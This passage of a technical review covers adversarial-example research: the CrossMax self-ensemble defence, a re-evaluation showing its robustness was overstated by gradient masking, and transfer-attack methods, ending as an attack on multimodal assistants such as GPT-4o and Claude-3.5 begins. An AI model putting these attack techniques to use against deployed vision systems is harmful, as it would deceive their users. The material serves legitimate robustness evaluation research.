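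1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit. Its favourite class now scores 0 and all others score below 0.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor gives the class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, or the $k$-th highest score, and choose the class with the highest result.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Three predictors score an image of a dog, and an attacker has fooled the third.

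| Predictor | Logits for dog, car, cat | After step 1 | After step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −1 |
| Second | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Third (attacked) | 2, 12, 1 | −10, 0, −11 | −10, 0, −8 |
| Median | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, −1, −1 |

The mean logits are 3.67 for dog, 5.67 for car and 1 for cat, so averaging picks car. CrossMax picks dog, which scores 0, while car and cat each score −1. The attacker could raise the third predictor's logit for car from 12 to 1,200 without changing this result. With an odd number of predictors and no exact ties, the median version picks whichever class a majority of them rank first, so the attacker has to make a second predictor rank car first.

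In this example, the median of the raw logits would also have picked dog, so the subtractions were not needed, but they guard against other ways the result could be skewed. A network's answer depends only on the differences between its logits, so adding 100 to all of them leaves its answer the same but distorts any comparison with other networks. Step 1 removes any such shift. Step 2 is meant to make a class win through steady support across predictors rather than through one outlying score.

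The order of the steps is essential. If step 2 comes first in the example, cat wins even though no predictor favours it. All three predictors give cat the same logit of 1, so subtracting the class maximum turns its score into 0 for every predictor, while dog and car end up with medians of −1 and −9.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested every combination of the two subtraction steps at 4/255. Robust accuracy improved only when both steps were applied in the intended order, reaching 22%. It was 4% with neither step, 4% with step 1 alone, 0% with step 2 alone, and 0% with the steps reversed.

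When the ensemble consists of one network's layers, the defence uses the third-highest score instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate and a median would give them too much influence. The exact choice seems to matter little on clean data or in ordinary use. *self ensembling resnet152*, the model card of an independent reproduction, reports a difference of about 1–2% between the second- and third-highest score. But replacing the median weakens the majority property. Once three layers rank a class first, that class scores 0, the highest possible. An attacker who makes three layers rank the same wrong class first can therefore tie it with the right class, however many layers still favour the right one.

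CrossMax also affects the attacker's gradients. In the worked example, dog's score is 0 and stays at 0 under any small change to the image, because the first two predictors continue to rank dog first. Its gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show how to lower the score. A gradient search can still try to raise car's score, but that score depends on the second predictor alone, and a different predictor may supply the median as the image changes. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from gradients that guide the search poorly.

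Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for this by replacing the final selection with a plain mean, which draws on every predictor. They used a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training. (CIFAR-100 has the same kind of tiny photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.)

| Subtractions | Robust accuracy, second-highest score | Robust accuracy, mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 40.6% |
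| Step 1 only | 46.9% | 48.4% |
| Step 2 only | 1.6% | 0% |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Step 1, then step 2 | 57.8% | 39.1% |

With both steps in the right order, switching to the mean reduced robust accuracy from 57.8% to 39.1%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan argue that accidental gradient masking would have caused a much larger fall. That is reasonable evidence against masking in the selection step, but not in the rest of the defence, because the model kept its noisy input in every version of the test and noise can also interfere with a gradient search. The sample may also have been very small, since every percentage in the comparison is a whole number of 64ths.

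The same rule can combine separately trained models, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried it on ten ResNet-18 classifiers. At an attack strength of 8/255, the robust accuracy of a plain mean or median fell to about 0%, while CrossMax kept some accuracy even at 10/255. The paper reports a 17-fold gain at 8/255 in the text but at 6/255 in the figure caption, which also gives a 12-fold gain on CIFAR-100. The ratio isn't very informative at either strength, because the ordinary ensemble's accuracy is close to zero. If the 22% at 4/255 came from these ten models, CrossMax should score no higher against stronger attacks, so a 17-fold gain would mean that the ordinary ensemble kept at most 1.3%.

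In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, the programmer KellerJordan tested another group of ten models. Attacks built against the corresponding standard ensemble and transferred to CrossMax cut its robust accuracy from about 77% to about 2%. An attack with full access to the defence should do at least as well as one transferred from a different target, so when the transferred attack does far better, gradient masking is the likely reason.

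### Results on the standard benchmark

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the complete defence at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of strong attacks that is the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. They used the suite's version for models with random components, which runs two refined forms of projected gradient descent one after the other. Because this version is slow, they ran it only at the end, on small samples, and did not tune the defence against it.

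| Dataset | What CrossMax combines | Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing (stacked input only) | 128 | 89.2% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Layers of one network | 128 | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three checkpoints of one run | 128 | 91.1% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Layers, then three separate runs | 128 | 90.2% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same, with adversarial training | 128 | 87.0% | 78.1% |
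| CIFAR-100 | Nothing (stacked input only) | 128 | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Layers of one network | 512 | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Three checkpoints of one run | 128 | 66.6% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Layers, then three separate runs | 512 | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same, with adversarial training | 512 | 61.2% | 51.3% |

The best defences on the leaderboard at the time had robust accuracies of 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, and both relied on heavy adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed that their defence ranked third on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. They then added light adversarial training, a few epochs on images attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method, and claimed a lead of about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100.

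On CIFAR-10, they attribute about 40 points of robust accuracy to the stacked input, another 10 to the layers and 20 to combining three self-ensembles. On CIFAR-100, the stacked input and the layers each account for about half of the gain, and combining three self-ensembles adds only 2 points.

The headline figures of 72% and 48% combine networks from three separate training runs, so they are not pure self-ensemble results. The networks started from the same ImageNet weights, which makes them less independent than models with different architectures, but an attacker still has to fool all three. For variants of a single training run, the best figures are 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, both from checkpoints without intermediate layers. On CIFAR-10 the checkpoints scored 15 points higher than the layers, which is surprising because three checkpoints from consecutive epochs should be very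 similar and share most of their weaknesses. Either small changes in the weights decorrelate a network's mistakes more than expected, or combining the checkpoints made the attack's search less effective.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a smaller ResNet-18 from random weights, to check that the robustness did not come only from ImageNet pretraining. Its layer ensemble reached 64% robust accuracy on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and 77% accuracy on clean images. They trained it with mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Mixup improved robustness only when combined with the stacked input.

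The CIFAR-10 comparison with the leaderboard is statistically weak because it uses only 128 images. At that sample size, a robust accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test can't separate 71.9% from the leader's 73.7%. The 78.1% with adversarial training is only a little more than one standard error ahead of the leader. The CIFAR-100 results have larger samples. The paper gives an uncertainty of 2.65 points for the 48.2% result, which beats the old record by about twice that uncertainty. For the 51.3% result, it gives an uncertainty of 1.95 points, and the margin over the old record is more than four times as large.

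A more serious complication is how to count successful attacks on a randomised model. The headline figures measure accuracy when the finished adversarial images go through the network again. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also list the accuracy after each of the two attacks, which is lower. For the CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training, it is 40.6% and 37.3%, compared with 48.2%. This is probably because fresh noise leads the network to correctly classify some images that fooled it during the attack. By the stricter count, this model no longer beats the 42.7% record, and the version with adversarial training only just does, at 43.0%. On CIFAR-10, their best model scores 72.7% by this count, slightly below the leader.

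Which count is fairer depends on how many times the attacker can submit an image. The noise changes with each submission, so an image that worked before may fail when the attacker has only one try, but an attacker who can keep resubmitting it needs only one success.

The tests also used only tiny images and attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel. Fort and Lakshminarayanan list ImageNet-sized images and other kinds of perturbation as future work, and say they expect no difficulty with either.

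### The interpretability-robustness hypothesis

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence reflects their broader view that adversarial examples exist because training conveys human vision to a machine imperfectly. Labelled images teach the model the right answer in typical cases, so it agrees with people on new images and even noisy ones, but an attacker can search for the rare points where the model and people differ. This view leads them to the interpretability-robustness hypothesis, that a model resists attack if the changes that fool it usually make sense to a person.

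If the model answers "apple" only when a person would also call the image an apple, then a change too small for a person to notice can't produce that answer. The model would be robust because it agrees with human vision, and nobody would have to find adversarial images one by one and train on them.

Most of the evidence is visual. The researchers altered CIFAR-100 pictures over 400 gradient steps to raise the probability that the self-ensemble assigned to a chosen class. The attack on a pear added an edge that divided it into two apples. A cloud became the snow on a mountain, and an elephant turned green and spiky as the model's answer moved to "dinosaur". Starting from plain grey also produced recognisable pictures. The researchers published four of these for each of the 100 classes, so the results are not limited to a few lucky cases. The same procedure produced noise-like patterns on an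 ordinary ResNet-152 and only suggestive shapes on the leading adversarially trained model.

They also tested each model on images generated from the others. The other two models classified an apple generated from the multi-resolution network as an apple, but only the source model recognised the intended class in images generated from either of those two. This is better evidence than visual inspection because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a picture, though the published comparison covers only two classes.

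The pear and the elephant, however, could change by up to 128/255, 16 times the budget in the robustness tests. An attack with that much freedom can redraw a picture, so a model that produces recognisable apples at 128/255 may still fail on invisible noise at 8/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan do show some successful attacks on their most robust model and find them understandable. In one, the attack added a stalk to a crab whose body resembled a mushroom cap, and the model's answer changed from 90% crab to 40% mushroom.

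The recognisable images may also have an explanation other than robustness. In the same paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary, fragile classifiers by building the perturbation at many resolutions at once and adding noise and random shifts during the search, a technique they also used for images that transfer to commercial assistants. The search method alone can therefore make an attack interpretable. Their defended network has the resolutions, noise and shifts built into its input, so any gradient that passes through it is subject to much the same influences. Such an input should produce recognisable attacks whether or not the network is robust.

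*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* claims that the defence is not robust even though its gradients look meaningful to people. If this is right, the defence is a counterexample to at least the simple form of the hypothesis.

Fort has since argued that some successful attacks at 8/255 also change what people see, so it is unfair to count them as failures of the model. At a lecture in November 2024 he showed an audience two attacked images, a house that his model labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain". Given a short list of classes to choose from, the audience mostly chose the same labels as the model.

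Two hand-picked images are very little evidence. CIFAR pictures are so small and blurred that a person may be unsure about them before any attack, and a short list of answers makes agreement more likely. Fort's note also gives no answers for the unattacked versions, so it doesn't show how much the perturbation changed people's answers. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks mixed with the originals, without telling them which images were attacked. Until someone runs that test, it is unknown how many of the defence's measured failures are images that people would also misread.

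## What stronger attacks on that defence found

The robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack is an upper limit on the true value, because the suite counts an image as safe whenever its attacks fail to fool the model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that AutoAttack cannot measure how close its attacks come to the worst case. A high score may therefore result from a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

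In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr argued in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that Fort and Lakshminarayanan's scores came from weak attacks. After finding that an error had made their own attacks too strong, they revised the paper with Schlarmann, Croce and Hein under the title *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Croce and Hein had introduced the main gradient attacks in AutoAttack, the original test. The corrected results below come from attacks on a demonstration version of the defence that Fort had made public, using 100 test images at the usual 8/255.

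### Two signs of gradient masking

One way to look for gradient masking is to plot the loss at many points around an image. If the resulting surface is smooth, the slope at one point is a good guide to where the loss is higher nearby. Zhang and colleagues found that the defence's loss surface was spiky, which they attribute to its randomness and its way of combining predictions. The network adds fresh noise on each pass, so the loss varies even when the image stays the same. CrossMax, the aggregation rule, adds kinks because a tiny change to the image can switch which layer supplies a class's score.

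Spikes in the loss can badly mislead a search that follows the local slope. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit moved in some direction, but a fine sine-wave ripple adds a slope that varies between −10 and 10. The total slope then varies between −9 and 11, and it points the wrong way at 47% of positions. The search does little better than chance, although moving steadily in the original direction would reach a high loss.

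This may also explain how the defence can have misleading gradients and still produce the recognisable pears and dinosaurs in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's pictures. They used 400 steps and allowed very large changes to the image, so the search could average out the ripples and follow the broad trend. An attack limited to 8/255 can change each pixel far less, which makes that averaging harder.

The other diagnostic was a unit test, a small check with a known right answer. The tester alters the defended model slightly so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the perturbation budget, then runs the attack to see whether it finds one. A sound attack should pass nearly every time, but the attack from the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

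That result means the original evaluation could easily have missed adversarial examples. It can't be used to calculate a corrected robust accuracy, because finding an adversarial example that is guaranteed to exist in an altered model is a different task from fooling the unaltered one.

### How the robust accuracy fell

Diagnostics only cast doubt on a defence. Zhang and colleagues had to find adversarial examples to show that this defence was weak, and they strengthened the attack in stages.

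| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer projected gradient descent | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the same model with mean aggregation | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Best combination | 10.9% | 13.6% |

With 100 images, each figure has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so the small steps are uncertain. The overall falls of 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100 are far too large to be due to chance.

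The first improvement was to run projected gradient descent for more steps. When gradients are noisy, the wrong moves tend to cancel over many steps, while moves in a consistent direction add up. The longer run lowered robust accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. An evaluation is suspect when a plain search with more steps beats its refined suite of attacks, because the suite seems to have stopped too early.

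The next attack transferred adversarial images between two versions of one model. Zhang and colleagues kept the network and its weights but replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' predictions, which made the model easier to attack. They built the perturbations on this version, then fed the resulting images to the original defence. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 54.0% to 32.6%, the largest single drop in the series.

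The CrossMax example from the previous section shows why the averaged version is a better guide for the attacker. If the attacker lowers the first predictor's logit for "dog" from 5 to 4.5, dog's CrossMax score doesn't change, but the plain average falls from 3.67 to 3.5. Every layer contributes to the average, so the attacker can see each small gain.

Many of these images fooled the real defence. They would have failed against CrossMax if the search had only driven one layer to an extreme score, so the perturbations must have misled several layers together. This is a serious problem for the idea behind the defence, because for many images a perturbation within 8/255 can fool enough layers despite the decorrelation between them.

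KellerJordan's transfer attack on ten separately trained networks had worked the same way. Evaluators have also used the technique outside this dispute, on a CIFAR-10 defence listed by RobustBench that adds a special block to an existing robust network. The defence scored 71.3% against AutoAttack alone and 64.2% once the evaluators added perturbations built on the network without the block.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan came close to running this test. They replaced the final selection step with a mean, attacked each version separately and compared the scores. They did not report testing the original on the images that fooled the mean version. If they had, any image that fooled both would have lowered the original's reported robustness, whatever the original's gradients looked like.

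**Averaging over the randomness.** A gradient from a single pass partly reflects that pass's random draw of noise, shifts and contrast. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which attacks the average loss over many draws. If $r_j$ stands for the random choices in pass $j$, the attacker estimates the gradient of the average loss by

$$\nabla_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[J(f_{r}(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{x} J(f_{r_j}(x), y).$$

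Averaging $m$ passes divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{m}$. If the noise at one pixel is normally distributed with a standard deviation three times the size of the true gradient, a single pass gets the gradient's sign wrong 37% of the time. Averaging 36 passes reduces the standard deviation to half the size of the true gradient and the error rate to 2%, but takes 36 times as much compute.

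In Zhang and colleagues' series, this averaging step lowered robust accuracy from 32.6% to 27.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.2% to 19.5% on CIFAR-100. Randomness may have mattered more than these drops suggest, because the step came after two others and the longer search may already have removed part of the noise. The original paper had also used averaging against this defence, since its version of AutoAttack includes an adjustment for randomised models. Averaging alone can't help an attack much if the aggregation rule hides the gradient in every pass.

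The strongest combination of techniques reduced the defence's accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Scionis and colleagues explain that combining attacks tends to help because no single attack is best for every image. Keeping the most effective perturbation for each image therefore gets closer to the worst case than any one attack does. An attack outside the combination could still lower accuracy further, so these figures are also upper limits on the defence's robust accuracy.

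### The error in the first version

The first version of the report had put the defence's robust accuracy near zero. Fort tried to reproduce this with his own code and couldn't, so he examined the code that Zhang and colleagues had used. Their attack ran in rounds, and each round was a correct run of projected gradient descent that kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point. But each new round took the previous round's finished image as its starting point, when it should have measured from the original photograph. Writing $x^{(n)}$ for the image after $n$ rounds, the code enforced

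$$\|x^{(n)} - x^{(n-1)}\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon, \quad \text{which guarantees only} \quad \|x^{(n)} - x\|_{\infty} \le n\epsilon .$$

Fort found that the largest change grew from 8/255 after one round to 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. The default of 20 rounds allows a change of up to 160/255, enough to turn a red value of 120 into anything from 0 to 255. Fort published one image from the attack with a change of about 83/255, and it is visibly damaged.

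Fort found the problem shortly before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Zhang confirmed it by email on 10 December, and Tramèr apologised for it publicly two days later. Fort's own note followed in January 2025.

The error invalidates the near-zero figures, because an attack at ten or twenty times the budget doesn't measure robustness at 8/255. But the original claims still don't hold, since with the budget enforced the defence keeps less than a third of the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack. The defence therefore retains some robustness, as Fort argued, but the original evaluation greatly overstated it, as Zhang and colleagues argued.

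### Different models, different figures

Fort also ran bounded adaptive attacks and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He attacked a different model from the one that scored 13.6%, so the two results don't contradict each other. His model uses all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, and he calls it significantly stronger than the demonstration version, which he wrote quickly as a public notebook.

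| Model | Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original paper, layers of one network | AutoAttack | 46.3% |
| Original paper, three self-ensembles from separate runs | AutoAttack | 48.2% |
| Demonstration version | AutoAttack | 47.9% |
| Demonstration version | Zhang and colleagues' best combination | 13.6% |
| 54-layer version | Fort's adaptive attack | Over 20%, preliminary |

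The demonstration version looks like a fair stand-in on CIFAR-100, where its AutoAttack score nearly matches the original headline score. On CIFAR-10 it scored 61.8%, between the 53.1% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported for a single self-ensemble and the 71.9% they reported for three combined. So finding out exactly how far the 71.9% would fall would require attacking the combined model itself, which the re-evaluation didn't do.

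Fort's figure is also hard to interpret, because his note doesn't give the number of images or whether his attack included transfer from an averaged version of the model, which was so effective against the demonstration version. The higher score may come from a better model, a weaker attack or both. If the true figure is close to 20%, the two sides nearly agree, and the figure is less than half the 46.3% that the original paper claimed for one network.

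A neutral test would apply the strongest attacks to the 54-layer version. The code for the independent reproduction in *self ensembling resnet152* is public, which makes such a test easier, but the reproduction's settings differ from the original's in ways that could matter. It trains at a learning rate of 0.0001, three times the rate that Fort and Lakshminarayanan found best for robustness. A poor result for the reproduction would therefore not show whether the original design or the training was at fault.

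### Can people's mistakes excuse the model's?

Fort also replies that some changes within 8/255 alter what a picture shows, so benchmarks should not count every changed answer as a failure. He cites the lecture audience, which mostly agreed with his model's labels for two attacked images.

Two images are enough to challenge a claim that this never happens, but not to show how often it does. Even if Fort had drawn the two at random from all successful attacks, agreement on both would be statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 22%. More viewers would improve the estimate for these two images but give no information about the others.

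The audience had to choose from a short list of labels, so the demonstration can show only that people found the model's label the most plausible one on the list. They might not have seen a road without being prompted, and a viewer who thought "a house, with something odd about the texture" had no way to say so.

The argument would also have to excuse many failures. The best combination of attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 13.6%, compared with 47.9% under AutoAttack. Excusing enough failures to close that gap would require people to misread about 34 of the 100 attacked images in the same way as the model. The same allowance would have to apply to competing defences, since some of their failures may be just as understandable.

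Fort's idea can be tested without human viewers. If the model fails mainly when a picture has truly changed, it should fail far less at budgets too small to change the picture for anyone, such as 2/255. It would support Fort if the 54-layer version's accuracy under strong adaptive attacks stayed high at small budgets and fell steeply near 8/255, while a collapse by 2/255 would be strong evidence against him. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting robust accuracy at every budget for a separate reason, which is that rankings at a single budget are unstable. When they moved away from RobustBench's reference budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places, though that result limited the total size of the perturbation, whereas the tests here limit the largest change to any pixel value.

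### Where this leaves the defence on the leaderboard

In April 2026, the best robust accuracies on RobustBench at 8/255 were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images and the CIFAR-100 model on 50 million. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed in 2024 to have beaten almost exactly these records, but their self-ensemble defence appears on neither list.

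The defence's fall was also unusually large by the standards of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, which gives each entry's score against AutoAttack and the lowest score that any known attack has produced. The two scores are within about 0.1 points of each other for 37 of the 38 entries. The exception is MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to an already trained network. It scored 44.78% against AutoAttack, apparently a new record, until evaluators used a smooth substitute for the filter when computing gradients and reduced the score to 42.25%. The demonstration version of the self-ensemble fell by 34 points. A close match may sometimes mean only that nobody has tried harder to break the defence, but AutoAttack seems more dependable for ordinary adversarially trained networks than for defences that add noise or unusual operations.

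The demonstration version's 13.6% would place it below every entry on the CIFAR-100 list, where the lowest score is 18.95%. A score just above 20% would put the 54-layer version second from the bottom. On CIFAR-10, 10.9% is far below the 44.04% that RobustBench gives for the 2017 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which is itself only about 2 points below the 46% they first reported.

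## Attacks on variants of one classifier, tested on other models

Attackers used variants of a single network years before Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on them. These attackers vary many of the same things, such as the layers, the weights and the random noise inside the network, but they judge their adversarial examples by how well they transfer to a separately trained classifier. Variants share most of their weights and therefore many of their mistakes, so in theory they should improve transfer only modestly. The measured gains range from about 2 percentage points to nearly 50.

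### How attackers make the variants

Wang and colleagues describe four main methods in their review of February 2026. The oldest, Ghost Networks, dates from 2020 and needs no extra training. It randomly changes the surrogate in two ways. First, it applies dropout at many layers at once, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero. Second, it randomly scales the skip connections, which carry the input of a group of layers past those layers and add it to their output. If the input is $z$ and the layers compute $F(z)$, an ordinary ResNet passes on $z + F(z)$, while a ghost network passes on $\lambda z + F(z)$, where $\lambda$ is a random number close to 1. Each set of random changes gives a slightly different network, and the attacker optimises one perturbation against many of these networks.

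Naseer and colleagues made a self-ensemble out of a vision transformer. Such a network cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks. A classifier then reads the output of the last block. All blocks produce output of the same shape, so the same classifier can follow any of them. Early tokens are not yet in a form that the classifier can use, so a small trained module refines them first. If $h_l$ is the output of block $l$, $r_l$ the refinement and $g$ the shared classifier, the attacker raises the sum

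$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} J\big(g(r_l(h_l(x+\delta))),\, y\big).$$

This attack is the counterpart to the layer classifiers in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence. It searches for a perturbation that misleads the network at all depths at once.

LGV ("large geometric vicinity") collects different weights by training an already trained surrogate further at a high learning rate and saving several copies along the way. The large steps keep the weights moving around a wide region of good solutions instead of settling at one point. The attack goes through the copies one at a time in random order, so each step needs the gradient of only one network.

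The More Bayesian Attack also varies the weights. It treats the right weights as uncertain, because many settings fit the training images about equally well. It represents this uncertainty with a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over the settings, given the images. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the attacker approximates it with a single run of fine-tuning. They then draw several sets of weights from the approximation and attack them together, as they would an equally weighted ensemble of separate models.

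### The older methods under one protocol

Wang and colleagues tested all four methods on 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The untargeted attacks ran for ten steps, with momentum in most cases. The targets were eight normally trained classifiers (four convolutional networks and four transformers) and five defended systems. One of the five is an adversarially trained network, and the other four are designed to remove the perturbation or mask it with random noise.

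The published averages include the surrogates, which favours attacks with more surrogates. The averages below exclude them and cover only the four transformers and the five defended systems.

| Attack | Surrogate | Success, four transformers | Success, five defended systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum attack | ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Ghost Networks | Variants of ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 34.5% |
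| LGV | Variants of ResNet-50 | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| More Bayesian Attack | Variants of ResNet-50 | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| Equally weighted ensemble | ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 | 54.4% | 50.4% |

The second column is partly inferred, because Wang and colleagues list the same four surrogates for every ensemble attack. That can't be right for Ghost Networks, which succeeded on 99% of images against ResNet-50 but only 77% against VGG-16. If it had used VGG-16 as a surrogate, it would have scored close to 100% on that model. A targeted test shows the same problem for the More Bayesian Attack, which reached 97% against ResNet-50 and 39% against Inception-v3. The evidence is weaker for LGV, which scored 91% against ResNet-50 and 81% against Inception-v3.

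Ghost Networks raised success against VGG-16 from 58% to 77% but hardly changed the transformer average, because success against one transformer, Swin, fell from 28% to 10%. The Swin figure may be an error, since success rose on every other target except ResNet-50 itself. On the other three transformers, average success rose from 21% to 30%, still far below the four-model ensemble's 51%.

The figures for defended systems overstate the strength of every attack because they include mistakes the system would have made on the original photograph. The adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of images even under the weakest attacks, and 49% under the More Bayesian Attack.

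The vision-transformer self-ensemble doesn't fit in the table because its surrogate is a transformer. It succeeded on an average of 69% of images against the four convolutional networks, 56% against the four transformers and 41% against the defended systems. The benchmark has no plain attack on the same surrogate, so it doesn't show what the extra classifiers contributed. The nearest comparison is with nine other attacks that use the vision transformer ViT as their surrogate. On the twelve targets other than ViT, the self-ensemble averages 54%, which ranks sixth of the ten attacks, and the best attack averages 74%.

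### Limited diversity or better surrogates?

Wang and colleagues conclude that self-ensembles tend to do worse than other ensembles, and they attribute this to the limited diversity of the members. Ghost Networks and LGV fit that description, but the More Bayesian Attack does not, even though its samples are also variants of one surrogate. It had the highest average of the eight ensemble attacks in the benchmark, 74.1% over all 13 targets, compared with 67.1% for the runner-up, which used separately trained models. Wang and colleagues credit its success to sampling from a posterior instead of relying on a few fixed networks.

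The same thing happened in the targeted tests. The More Bayesian Attack averaged 41% against the four transformers, and the equally weighted ensemble averaged less than 1%. But the ensemble's search seems to have gone badly, since it reached the chosen label on only 40% of images against VGG-16, one of the usual surrogates. SASD-WS had the highest overall average. It retrains its source model and then rescales the weights to imitate an ensemble of pruned versions of that model. So the two best targeted ensemble attacks imitate or sample variants of one model.

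The benchmark doesn't measure diversity, and another explanation fits the order of the results just as well. Ghost Networks leaves the trained weights unchanged. LGV and the More Bayesian Attack train the surrogate further, so their gains may come partly from a better surrogate and only partly from having many versions of it. The Distribution Relevant Attack makes this plausible. It fine-tunes one network so that the network's gradients follow the distribution of images in each class, then attacks it without an ensemble. It succeeded on 82% of images against the transformers and 82% against the defended systems, well above every ensemble in the table.

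An experiment could separate the two explanations by attacking the fine-tuned surrogate once with a single set of weights and once with many samples, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. They also caution against directly comparing categories of attack, because attackers can combine methods from several. The Distribution Relevant Attack belongs to a different category from the ensembles.

### Feature Tuning Mixup

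*Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, November 2024) studies targeted attacks that start from one classifier, the surrogate. Its method allows a cleaner comparison between a second copy of one surrogate and a second model. The method builds on Clean Feature Mixup, which disturbs the surrogate during the search by mixing in features (the numbers one layer passes to the next) from other, unattacked pictures. A perturbation that produces the target label despite this interference depends less on the exact workings of the surrogate.

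Clean features are random, and nothing about them is specific to the attack in progress. Liang and colleagues added a disturbance that the attack learns as it goes along, and that works directly against the perturbation. With $\Delta$ for the disturbances at the various layers, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{\Delta} \; J\big(f(x+\delta;\, \Delta),\, y^{*}\big).$$

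The image changes so as to lower the loss for the target label $y^{*}$, while the disturbances change so as to raise it. Solving the inner problem fully in every round would be expensive, so each round does the following:

1. Add the current disturbance to the features at each of the deeper layers. Its length is 1% of the length of the features.
2. Pick layers at random, each with probability 0.1. At those layers, mix in clean features from another picture with a weight of up to 75%.
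3. Compute the gradients for the image and for the disturbances in one backward pass. Update the image and the disturbances at the picked layers, and carry the other disturbances over to the next round.

Each round therefore uses a different variant of the surrogate and takes little more computation than an ordinary round. The variants must still classify images reasonably well, though. When Liang and colleagues disturbed every layer in every round, the surrogate recognised only 3.8% of unattacked images and the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero. This is an extreme case of the trade-off Yao and colleagues describe between strong surrogates and diverse ones.

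FTM-E, the ensemble variant, uses two copies of the same surrogate. Each copy gets independent disturbances, and the attack optimises one perturbation against both. It uses a second architecture only if the attacker adds one.

Liang and colleagues ran 300 rounds at 16/255 on 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On the 14 held-out classifiers, a plain attack with random resizing reached the target label on 30% of images on average. Clean Feature Mixup reached 54%, the learned disturbances raised that to 58%, and the second copy to 60%. Most of the improvement came from the older idea of mixing in clean features. The second copy nearly doubled the computing time, from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds per image, for an extra 2 to 3 points. It helped more with Inception-v3, a much poorer surrogate in these tests, raising the average from 28% to 35%.

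They also combined different surrogates, so we can use their figures to compare two copies of one model directly with two different models. LeViT, the second surrogate here, is a transformer that borrows parts of its design from convolutional networks. The averages cover six convolutional networks and four transformers that none of the attacks used as a surrogate.

| Networks in the attack | Six convolutional targets | Four transformer targets |
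| --- | --- | --- |
| One ResNet-50 | 71% | 20% |
| Two copies of ResNet-50 | 73% | 23% |
| One LeViT | 47% | 65% |
| Two copies of LeViT | 54% | 73% |
| One ResNet-50 and one LeViT | 83% | 70% |

Replacing one of two ResNet-50 copies with LeViT improves the attack far more than adding the second copy did. Against transformers, however, two copies of LeViT do slightly better than the mixed pair, so a self-ensemble can compete when its one surrogate resembles the target. The mixed pair is the only one of the five that does well on both kinds of target, which matters when the attacker doesn't know which kind they face.

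In a further test, the copies helped more when they differed more. With ViT as the surrogate, attacks using two copies that both received the image at full size had a 22% success rate on ten convolutional networks. When one copy received the image at half size, the rate rose to 34%, and the time per image stayed at about 3.8 seconds.

### Four assistants and a yes-or-no question

Liang and colleagues then tried the attack on multimodal assistants. They chose 100 images at random, built the perturbations with two copies of ViT, and gave the perturbed images to two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Claude-3.5, and two with public weights, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2-VL. They asked each model whether each image was a photo of the target label, yes or no.

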